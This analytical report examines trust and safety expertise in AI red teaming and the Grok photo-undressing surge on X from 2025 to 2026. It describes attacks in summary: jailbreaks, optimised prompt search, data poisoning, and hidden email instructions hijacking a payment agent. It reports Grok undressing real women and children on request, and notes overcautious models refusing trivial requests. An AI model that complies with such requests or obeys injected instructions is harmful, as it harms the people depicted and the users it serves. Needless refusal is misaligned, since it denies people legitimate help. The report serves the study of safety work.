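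Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Classifiers do the first round of checking, assessing text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). If the reviewers could not keep up, either the classifiers were sending them too much or OpenAI employed too few of them.

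What a safety team is told to look for matters as much as its size. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, even though some users were having conversations with ChatGPT that fed delusions or helped them plan suicide.

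An experienced investigator from a social media company would expect to find fraud, influence operations and child exploitation. The tests of GPT-4 in 2023 had also covered requests for advice on self-harm, so OpenAI knew about that danger before the launch but didn't look for it in the same way afterwards. Somebody had to notice that a chatbot can harm a user who doesn't want to abuse anyone, and then persuade the company to search for such cases.

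Reviewers also have to decide when to involve the police. In February 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had banned a person who later carried out a deadly school shooting, without informing the authorities, and the Canadian government threatened to intervene. OpenAI had enforced its own rules, but banning an account only stops someone from using the product, and contacting the authorities is a job for a legal response team.

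The public evidence about Anthropic concerns enforcement more than staffing. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons research takes specialists that most social media companies never needed. Google has promoted its AI red team as "ethical hackers" and, according to Gillespie and colleagues, made a short film about the team. Google's model cards also mention specialist testers and a council that reviews models before launch.

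None of these sources provides a breakdown like the one Australia's regulator obtained from X Corp. A team described as "small" could have 10 people or 100, and a company's list of blocked attacks doesn't show what share of the misuse it stopped.

### Budgets and responsible AI departments

Many companies that employed trust and safety staff were also building AI, so staff could sometimes work on it without changing employers. But Alice, a vendor formerly called ActiveFence, says that companies often gave the job of making AI safe, and the money for it, to new responsible AI departments rather than to trust and safety teams.

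In its first example, from early 2023, a trust and safety leader at a large multinational had set aside money for generative AI safety while the company was sharply cutting her budget and staff. She then discovered that the company had assigned this work to a new responsible AI department. The vendor says the same happened to many trust and safety leaders at major technology companies.

At another company, a trust and safety manager with a small team of investigators and moderators did get the task of advising on model safety. The team did not understand the basics of the technology and paid for services it could not properly judge. It refused to let the company's AI safety team talk to its vendors because it feared losing control of the project. The company eventually removed the manager's team from the work. A third contact, a senior trust and safety executive, did not know which department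 was responsible for AI safety.

These stories are anonymous, and Alice has an interest in them because it sells to both kinds of department. It advises trust and safety staff to direct their AI colleagues to suitable vendors, often the ones trust and safety teams already use, which could bring Alice a second customer in the same company. Still, a vendor is well placed to notice when a different department starts paying, and the story about the manager is unflattering to Alice's traditional customers.

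If the account is broadly right, a head count of trust and safety staff measures the wrong department for many AI launches. A company could cut that team by a third and still have more people reviewing its launches if it spent the savings on responsible AI, or it could keep the whole team and never have it review the new product. Responsible AI departments also faced cuts, as Microsoft's ethics and society team did.

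The new departments also had different knowledge. In the vendor's experience, they often consisted of machine learning engineers, product managers and people with a background in ethics, fairness and bias. Such a group might test carefully whether an image generator shows doctors of both sexes, and give less thought to how someone could use it to produce sexual images of children. Alice also says that some AI safety teams wrote their policies as an afterthought. They concentrated on the model before launch, while trust and safety staff were used to watching what people did with a finished product. (How well those skills carry over to testing AI is a separate question.)

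Alice mentions one exception, an unnamed large technology platform that was setting up a new team inside its trust and safety department to red team all its generative AI products. A single case isn't evidence of a trend, but it shows that moving this work to responsible AI departments was a management choice and could be reversed.

### Who can influence a launch

Trust and safety expertise can reach an AI product through permanent staff, consultants or vendors. A tester might discover, three weeks before release, that an image-editing tool will undress people in photographs if the request mentions a medical purpose.

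A permanent employee can explain a problem to the engineers, check their fix and, if invited to the release meeting, raise the problem again there. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees usually have job security and technical knowledge but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Their essay draws on earlier research into this kind of labour and does not include a new study of red teams.

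A consultant may know far more about sexual abuse than anyone on the staff, but the assignment may end before the engineers have fixed the tool. The company can then release it without telling the consultant what changed. According to the essay, outside experts often receive free use of a model, reputation or the chance of a job instead of money. Someone hoping for a job might hesitate to recommend delaying a release.

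Vendors can supply a large group of specialists quickly. Amazon used ActiveFence to test its Nova models for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes the firm as a team of more than 150 subject matter experts. Amazon used other specialists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some of ActiveFence's experts may well have come from platforms that had cut their staff, in which case Amazon used their knowledge without hiring them. However, a vendor mostly tests what its customer orders, so even its best investigator may never find a problem with sexual images if the order leaves them out.

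Cheaper testing draws even less on trust and safety experience. Early in its work on language models, Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful answers out of the largest language models. Large groups try things that a small team would not think of, but they have no part in deciding what the company does with the results.

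### Why nobody has counted the moves

Job titles make it hard to measure how many trust and safety staff moved into AI companies. TSPA tells job seekers that companies often list trust and safety jobs under legal, product or operations, and advises applicants who can't find an opening to consider a related product job. A policy writer who follows that advice may do much the same work as before, but a count based on the words "trust and safety" would miss them. The two fields' professional networks also overlap. Harvard's *My own journey into this space* (2026) lists TSPA and the Integrity Institute as career resources alongside the job board of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risks.

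*New talent is coming to AI safety*, an account from outside the companies, draws on interviews with experienced professionals who were moving into the field from technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. It does not list trust and safety as a separate background, though "technology" or "policy" could include it. A small set of interviews would also be a poor way to estimate how many people moved from trust and safety.

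Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) claims that people from "counter-disinformation" work are moving into AI safety. The group campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry and sees this as a threat. The examples include a researcher who was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. Someone who studied disinformation at a think tank may never have worked on a company's trust and safety team, so the examples, even if accurate, are weak evidence of where the laid-off staff went.

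By May 2023 Twitter alone had about 850 fewer trust and safety staff, not counting moderators, than before Musk's purchase. If all of the roughly 50 people who tested GPT-4 had come from that group, which is impossible given their range of fields, they would have made up about 6 per cent of it. AI companies and their vendors employ many more people than that panel, so the share of departing staff who moved into AI work could be larger, but the documented cases are far too few to account for most of those who left.

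A proper study would track the jobs of people who worked in trust and safety at several large platforms in October 2022 over the next few years. It would have to include contractors, who are less likely to describe the work on a public profile, and consultants whose agreements forbid them to name a client. It would also need to record people's new duties, because a former child-safety investigator who now sells moderation software would count as having moved into AI but, unlike one who approves image generators at OpenAI, could not stop a launch.

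## Studies of AI red teaming: which trust and safety skills carry over

An AI company benefits from hiring a former abuse investigator only if the investigator's knowledge applies to testing AI products. Studies of AI red teaming are the best available evidence on whether it does, but most examine how people do the work and include little about their previous jobs.

### How alike the work is

Gillespie and colleagues argue in detail that red teaming resembles content moderation. Red teamers look for graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, human trafficking, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation, and social media moderators look for nearly the same things. In both fields, companies often learned of a harm from users' complaints or critical news stories.

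Social media and AI companies also both began by letting their own engineers and other employees decide what was harmful. Early social media moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and platforms that relied on their own staff often underestimated harms to women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. An engineer who tests a chatbot can make the same mistake, because they probably understand the model but may know little about the language, history or law that would make an answer dangerous in another country.

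Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies starting to outsource red teaming, often overseas, as social media companies did with moderation. They expect the same problems of insecure jobs, weak legal protection and psychological harm to follow.

Red teamers have to help make the material they assess, while moderators review what other people have made. To test whether a chatbot would assist a sex trafficker, a tester may pose as one, invent a plan and judge how useful the answer was. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats this role-play as a source of mental health risks distinct from those of moderation, so years of reviewing posts may not prepare someone for it. Trust and safety staff do know something about limiting the harm, though, and Anthropic consulted them when designing protections for the crowdworkers who tested its early models.

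Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay rather than an empirical study, so they did not measure how far the two jobs overlap or whether former moderators find more flaws than other testers do. Jobs that deal with the same harms can still require different abilities. Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft Research but say they used no internal company information.

Some interview evidence supports the comparison. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red teaming events. It traces red teaming partly to the hackers companies began hiring as security testers, and partly to content moderation, where companies learned that people can do serious harm without breaking into anything.

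Some security professionals do not accept trust and safety as a second origin of AI red teaming. One told the researchers that colleagues get annoyed when people who test for fairness or ethics call it red teaming. Another said the job had always been to tell a company that it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. In military and security work, a red team examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. By that older standard, the safety staff at SnickSnack, the textbook's invented company, were closer to red teaming when they questioned the plan for short videos than someone who types offensive requests into a chatbot.

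### What red teamers can get changed

A tester who can recognise a danger may still find it too late, or fail to persuade anyone to fix it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They included company employees, outsourced testers, engineers who tested as a second job, a product manager, an outside expert on crisis management and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red teaming experience, and nobody had more than four. Their average age was 26, and two were women.

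Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed release date. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defending "blue team" win to avoid trouble later.

Another participant's team tested an AI weather forecasting system. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports it produced and thought they might attract people on social media. Then the team got into the system's back end and paused its weather sensors, exploiting a design flaw that the defenders could not repair. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

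Ren and colleagues call this "organizational resistance", and use "organizational mediocracy" for companies that do just enough to keep a regulator away. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company in AI safety. Under this approach, testing can shrink to a checklist. An outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. These tests miss abuse that the people who wrote the list had not thought of, as do tests generated from a written policy.

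Testers' familiarity with a product can also limit how they attack it. One participant said that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it in the ways those colleagues expected. A manager told another team to use its imagination and avoid methods already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those, but nobody checked whether they had. Ren and colleagues call such habits "organizational inertia".

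The red teams were usually smaller and more junior than the teams whose systems they tested. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. At one company, managers gradually assigned all testing of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about its effects or left.

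Few participants used research on real users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague answers such as "teenagers" or "only consumers". Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stay hidden until a product is in use. A company that had kept the staff who read users' complaints would have had a better chance of anticipating those risks, provided it involved those staff early.

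The study applies only partly to American companies. Government lists of banned terms shaped some of the testing, and several participants worked on products for fashion, shopping or schools, which have far fewer users and uses than a general chatbot. University researchers do not face a company's launch date. Inexperience may also explain some of the low status, because people in their first year have little influence in most departments. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how common these pressures are, even in China.

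Late discoveries also meet resistance outside China. According to Jeff Allen, Facebook employees could warn about a problem for a year before bad publicity got it fixed. For an American AI launch, the study is most useful as a source of questions for an investigator: when testing began, who could delay the product, and whether anyone told the testers to stop.

Interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) give some separate support to the finding about users. The 22 interviewees, who create or assess the prompt sets used in red teaming, tended to overlook the setting in which someone uses a model, the kind of conversation, and who the user is. For example, a question about losing weight may be harmless from most adults but dangerous from a teenager with an eating disorder, especially after 20 earlier questions about food. A dataset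 that tests one question at a time, with no information about the person asking, can't capture this difference.

### The "security theater" criticism

Red teaming became a popular response to concerns about AI in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October, since rescinded, mentioned it eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether this confidence in red teaming was justified. They examined six publicly reported exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models that volunteers tested at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers.

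A study of six AI red-teaming exercises found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting its results. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold a model. Specific examples of these findings were public for only three exercises. Developers described various fixes, but often in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they had worked.

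Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer. But in every case they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They also accepted that companies might do effective work in private.

None of the six exercises blocked a release, but this is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for reports and news stories, and a company that quietly abandons a product has little reason to publish a report on it. Red teaming can succeed without stopping a launch if the developer fixes the flaw. But all six exercises ended in release, so there is no sign that the testers had the authority to prevent one. Feffer and colleagues suspected that conflicts of interest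 might keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams might recommend it but lack the power to insist.

In their cases, crowdworkers and volunteers usually had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and kept returning to harms that were easy to provoke. Subject experts chose other risks and explored them in more depth. The experts also had more time, in two cases as part of testing that lasted six or seven months, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from their expertise. It suggests, though, that replacing a few specialists with a large crowd would change which flaws a company finds.

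*Security practices in AI development* (2025) supports the criticism that red teaming is "security theater". To explain it, the paper argues that AI companies acknowledge public fears and then point to red teaming as proof that they are already dealing with them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defends the practice as one tool among several but objects to its narrow technical focus, describing red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that needs more than technical testers.

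*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends returning to cybersecurity methods by testing whole systems instead of models alone and choosing targets through threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, how, and with what result. Critics of jailbreak research have complained, for instance, that testers celebrate getting forbidden instructions out of a chatbot without asking whether a web search would have found them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) takes up calls for large public exercises run by third parties, which few people had yet tried to carry out.

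Trust and safety experience would be useful in any of these reforms. Threat modelling, for example, draws on knowledge of who attacks, how, and what happens to the victims, which an investigator who has traced a blackmail gang already has. A cybersecurity team that built its threat models without such people could overlook threats to users, even if it protected the company's servers very well.

### Knowledge of harm and technical skill

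*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) sets out eight lessons from Microsoft's testing of more than 100 of its own products. The company's red team tries to imitate real attacks on finished systems, which a standard test of the underlying model would miss. The team found that automation can extend testing but does not replace human judgement, including that of subject experts. It also warns against assuming that every harmful conversation starts with a malicious user, because an ordinary person can get a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

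These lessons suggest that red teams benefit from people who have dealt with actual victims and offenders. However, Microsoft was describing its own work and did not compare its results with those of a team without such experts. The paper is good evidence of what experienced testers believe they need, but it provides little evidence of how often that expertise prevented a harmful release.

In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) report on workshops with 43 trust and safety experts from industry, civil society and universities. Between March 2024 and January 2025, they held a six-hour workshop in Asia, Europe or North America on each of five subjects: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The experts discussed how abusers were using generative AI and how defenders might use it against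 them.

Kelley and colleagues conclude that a significant barrier separates trust and safety analysts' knowledge from the technical skills they would need. Analysts specialise in a type of harm, and few also specialise in developing prompts, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on selected examples) or designing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software). The researchers recommend close collaboration between the two professions.

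This is the researchers' judgement about using AI to speed up investigations, not about red teaming, and they did not test anyone's skills. They also chose participants for their knowledge of abuse and gave everyone a 45-minute lesson on generative AI, although many already had extensive experience with it. Most of the researchers worked for Google, and the workshops took place in its offices. Still, red teams also use the missing skills, so the gap probably exists there too.

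Trust and safety workers may have fairly little to learn for the simplest kind of red teaming. Anyone who can write a sentence can try to mislead a chatbot, and the DEF CON event's organisers admitted novices and even children who could not program. Most of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had been red teaming for less than a year. An investigator with ten years' experience of fraud could probably learn to write test prompts faster than a new engineering graduate could learn how fraudsters think. Building an automated testing system or changing a model's training is much harder to learn on the job.

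### Skills that carry over directly

Knowledge of how offenders behave is probably the most valuable thing a trust and safety specialist can bring to a red team. A child-safety expert in the workshops had seen a "new set" of abuse images that someone had made with AI, showing a real victim from years earlier who is now an adult. Another expert described offenders working together to fine-tune models on existing abuse material and sharing technical advice.

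A tester without this background might check only whether an image tool refuses to create an invented child. An investigator who had worked on these cases would also check whether the tool can recreate a real person at an earlier age, and whether its filters treat a photograph of an adult as safe. An engineer can then turn those checks into thousands of test variations.

Specialists also recognise harmful outputs that look innocent. An extremism expert at the workshops described generated landscapes containing fragments of terrorist propaganda, which followers recognise but large platforms' moderation systems do not. A general tester, or a classifier not trained on such images, would also miss the propaganda.

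Lists of abuse types and experience in deciding what a policy should prohibit also transfer well. Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by whether people broadly agree that the risk studied is harmful. They judged that 69 dealt with risks on which people disagree, such as hate speech, and only 19 with risks on which they agree, such as leaking private information. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. A red team therefore spends much of its time on cases where somebody first has to decide what counts as a failure, which policy writers have done for years.

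Kelley and colleagues suggest that trust and safety experts could write "golden datasets", collections of examples with answers that specialists have agreed on. Developers could use these datasets to train safeguards and test them. The experts would then influence later tests that use the datasets, including automated ones, after their own assignment had ended.

"Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Experience handling ordinary users' complaints may help. Many trust and safety staff began in customer support, where they read thousands of messages from users who meant no harm and got into trouble anyway.

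Each specialist's knowledge is limited, however, and the five groups in the workshops described quite different situations. Generated images threaten to overwhelm the hash-matching system that child protection depends on. Scam investigators, who already used AI against well-organised criminals, expected an existing arms race to continue. Election specialists thought that AI had mostly worsened an old shortage of resources. Kelley and colleagues warn that a method that works in one of these fields may fail in another. A company that laid off its child-exploitation team could not replace it by asking its fraud experts to join the red team.

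### Skills that need adapting

Enforcement works differently for chatbots than for social networks. If a user posts a racist joke on a social network, a reviewer can remove it, look for copies and warn the user. If a chatbot writes the joke in a private conversation, the company has no post to take down, and the same request may produce a refusal the next time and a worse joke after that.

The company has to act on the system that produced the joke. It can retrain the model, filter requests or answers, or limit the account of someone who keeps trying. Each of these measures can affect millions of other conversations. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures made models so cautious that one refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. This problem may be more serious for child-safety investigators. Kelley and colleagues point out that a model that avoids every topic involving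 children also refuses to help the people who protect them.

Former moderators know from wrongly removed posts that efforts to stop harmful content can also block legitimate content, but they need to learn that a fix to an AI system affects many users at once. Mistakenly deleting a post harms one user, who can appeal, while a badly designed filter blocks everyone who asks a question similar to the one it targets. Most of those users will give up.

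Content policies may also need to change. A responsible AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that companies now have to judge content they generate themselves, and that people may take a model's words as the company's own. A social network might reasonably let a user insult a politician in crude language, but it could decide that its own chatbot should not write the same insult. Applying the old rule to the chatbot would then be too permissive, while banning all harsh criticism would make it useless for satire.

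Measurement is harder because the output varies. Microsoft's red team found that harms of this kind are probabilistic, so testers need detailed policies and repeated attempts to judge them consistently. Many studies report an "attack success rate", the share of attempts that get a forbidden result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often compare these rates when the tests measured different things.

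A reported success rate can depend heavily on how many times a team tries each request. Suppose a trick works on 5 per cent of attempts. A team that tries each request once will report a success rate of about 5 per cent. If another team tries each request ten times and counts a success whenever any attempt works, its expected rate is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. The product is equally dangerous in both cases. The second figure may better reflect what a persistent abuser could achieve, while the first may be closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

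Trust and safety analysts have some preparation for red teaming. Those who estimated how common hate speech was on a platform had to decide which posts to sample and what counted as a violation. To test a chatbot, they also have to choose which requests to make, how many times to try them and how long each conversation should be. Knowing how offenders work can help with those choices, since a blackmailer may try 200 times, while a curious teenager may try only twice.

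Any professional knowledge can need this sort of adjustment. One of Ren and colleagues' participants worked on a therapy chatbot whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot sent them, and had little patience for long ones, so the developers shortened the questionnaires. A trust and safety expert who writes a warning for social network users could similarly misjudge how people will react when a chatbot gives it.

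### Skills that trust and safety work rarely teaches

An extremism expert at the workshops said that, with the right jailbreak, a model would provide ideas for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Knowing how extremists ask questions may well have helped the expert get those answers, but it is not enough to judge how dangerous they were. It takes a biologist to tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, which step is missing, and whether the model has supplied anything a student could not find in a textbook. A tester without that knowledge may flag nonsense as dangerous or pass a plain-looking answer that solves the hardest part of the problem.

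Cybersecurity poses the same difficulty, and AI companies need people who can tell working attack code from code that only looks alarming. Microsoft's red team uses specialists for these subjects and for agents. An agent that reads its user's email and can make payments might follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a message. A former fraud investigator could predict what the criminal would want the agent to do, but a security engineer is needed to find every way the instructions could reach the agent and every permission it could misuse.

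Some red teaming also requires a detailed understanding of how models learn, which few people gain from reviewing reports of harassment. One university researcher in the Chinese study had access to the model's internal workings and used optimisation algorithms to search for successful prompts. Of the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 28 described attacks on a particular part of a system, such as poisoning its training data.

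Trust and safety layoffs would therefore do little to weaken a company's checks for biological weapons or poisoned training data, because the people who left could rarely do that work. But the layoffs could leave an image editor very well protected against hackers, with no one to consider how a jealous former partner might misuse a holiday photo.

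## The Grok image-editing launch on X, December 2025 to January 2026

In late December 2025, X gave its users a tool for altering photographs of real people, and within days many of them were using it to undress women and children in images. The tool ran on Grok, the chatbot of xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that already owned X when the tool launched.

Most of what outsiders know about the preparations comes from the Washington Post. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Some spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. The reporters obtained copies of some important documents, but the claims about warnings and team size each come from two people. Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions.

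### Looser rules during 2025

xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's work, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025 the company asked its human data team, which shapes Grok's answers, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to violent and sexual content. Managers were soon asking job candidates whether they could work with explicit material. By the summer, according to two people, the old instruction no longer applied. Someone who worked on the image generator was told that it was fine to label AI-made nude pictures of people. These labels serve to improve the model's output.

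Musk left his government job in May and began spending much of his time at xAI, sometimes sleeping at the office. Two people said he promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to the chatbot. xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion instructed to be jealous, possessive and sexually forward. Its image models also gained a "spicy mode" for explicit content, which the California Attorney General later singled out in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

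A company can offer sexual images of invented adults without letting users undress real people, but only if it can reliably distinguish between them. From spring 2025, the person working on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. This is one person's recollection, and the true rate could be much lower. Even if Grok complied half as often, it would not have had a working rule against such requests.

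The problem was also public by June 2025, when a post on X about how Grok would undress or edit photographs of real women on request got more than 27 million views. Executives at either company could have learned of it then, even without a safety team.

### The warnings at X and the safety team at xAI

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and written messages, that the AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly in breach of the law. They also knew that X's filters were poorly prepared, because hash matching does not recognise a newly edited photograph. But they struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact about their concerns.

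xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Vergnolle compares this number with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users of Grok in the last quarter of the year. The comparison is striking but a little misleading, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Image abuse was not its main subject. If xAI had hired 20 more experts in cyberweapons, the company would have matched its rivals on paper and might still have released the same photo editor.

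Other safety work at xAI depended on a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Siddiqui and colleagues do not say why, so the three may have resigned in protest, been dismissed or simply changed jobs. They were among the people best placed to question the image-editing launch, and xAI lost them in the same month it took place.

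### The surge

In December xAI added its editing tools to X, letting anyone with an account make AI pictures. A feature for altering real photographs appeared on 29 December, according to a report from the Independent republished by Newswav. Users could ask Grok to remove a person's clothes, put them in a bikini or change their pose. Grok had made such edits before, but now the tool was visible to all X users, and the results appeared on the network, where they could easily be shared. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said Grok worked differently from any other image-altering service.

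The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period and used AI to help sort the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. CCDH then applied that share to the total.

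The estimate for children is less certain than the overall one. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives it as 23,338, based on only about 101 images in the sample. Even if CCDH drew the sample at random and judged every picture correctly, sampling error means the real number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially for teenagers.

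CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, or users who edited pictures of themselves. CCDH also estimated that Grok generated 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children. Vergnolle describes these as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's estimate is neither a minimum nor a legal finding about each image.

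A total of 23,338 sexualised images of children over eleven days averages one about every 41 seconds, or 88 an hour. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports a much higher rate for all sexualised images, about 190 a minute.

Another widely quoted figure, 6,700 images an hour, comes from a separate count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The New York Times (2026) made a third, deliberately cautious estimate: at least 1.8 million images, or 41 per cent of Grok's posts, most likely showed sexualised women. The hourly rates look inconsistent until one sees what each count covers:

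| Count | Images included | Period | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women and children | 11 days | about 11,400 |
| CCDH | Sexualised images appearing to show children | 11 days | about 88 |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | 9 days | at least 8,300 |
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 24 hours in early January | about 6,700 |

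Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour covers people of all ages, so it can't be compared with the figure of one image of a child every 41 seconds. It is lower than CCDH's overall rate because Oh counted a single day and used a different definition and method. At a steady 6,700 an hour, Grok would have made about 1.8 million such images in 11 days. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million therefore comes from whether the count includes men and children. The three counts differ, but all are in the thousands of images per hour.

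### Restrictions and replies

X first blamed users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in early January X's Safety account said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Grok kept producing the images, although X also spoke of "isolated cases" and said it had already fixed a failure in its safeguards, according to Knobloch in *Media report*.

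On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users, which led critics to accuse the company of charging for abuse instead of stopping it. On 14 January it announced "technological measures" to prevent all users, including paying ones, from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). It also said it would block such images on X and in the separate Grok app "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". The Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the app afterwards, and The Verge found that Grok would still undress men.

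CCDH reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of minors in its sample were still available after the restrictions. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides for getting around the new limits were circulating openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)).

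Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. He added that Grok would allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, when adult settings were switched on in the United States.

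His first statement does not contradict CCDH, which counted sexualised images of children whether or not the children were naked. The claim about bugs is harder to accept, because someone working on the image generator had been seeing Grok comply with undressing requests for more than six months, and users needed only a photograph and a short instruction.

Musk also appeared to encourage the trend in his posts on X, and boasted that Grok had reached the top of the App Store in one country after another. Average daily downloads of the app rose by 72 per cent in the first 19 days of January, compared with the same period in December. The scandal brought the company the popularity Musk had been seeking, though the rise in downloads does not prove that anyone planned the scandal.

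xAI then tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team. It advertised for a manager to deal with law enforcement and for a technical employee who would build models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. These are standard trust and safety jobs at a social media company, and xAI was advertising them after the tool was already in use.

### Investigations up to December 2026

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, partly to establish whether X had sent it a special risk assessment for Grok before deployment. It says that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it has not found that X skipped the assessment. Opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome, according to PPC Land. A Commission official said that X lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

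X's annual risk reports make a proper assessment seem unlikely. Vergnolle examined all three and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X acknowledged that offenders work hard to evade controls on child sexual abuse material, yet classed the spread of that material on its platform as a "low risk item". The section on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. But the special assessment would be separate from the annual reports, and X could have sent the Commission one that outsiders have never seen. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

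Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided in February that xAI itself fell outside its jurisdiction, then announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts they controlled. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, but X fixed that fault, which had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case remained open, with another update due before the end of the year. Ofcom is still examining, among other questions, whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content, so two regulators are now examining what X documented before the launch. Ofcom can fine a company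 up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

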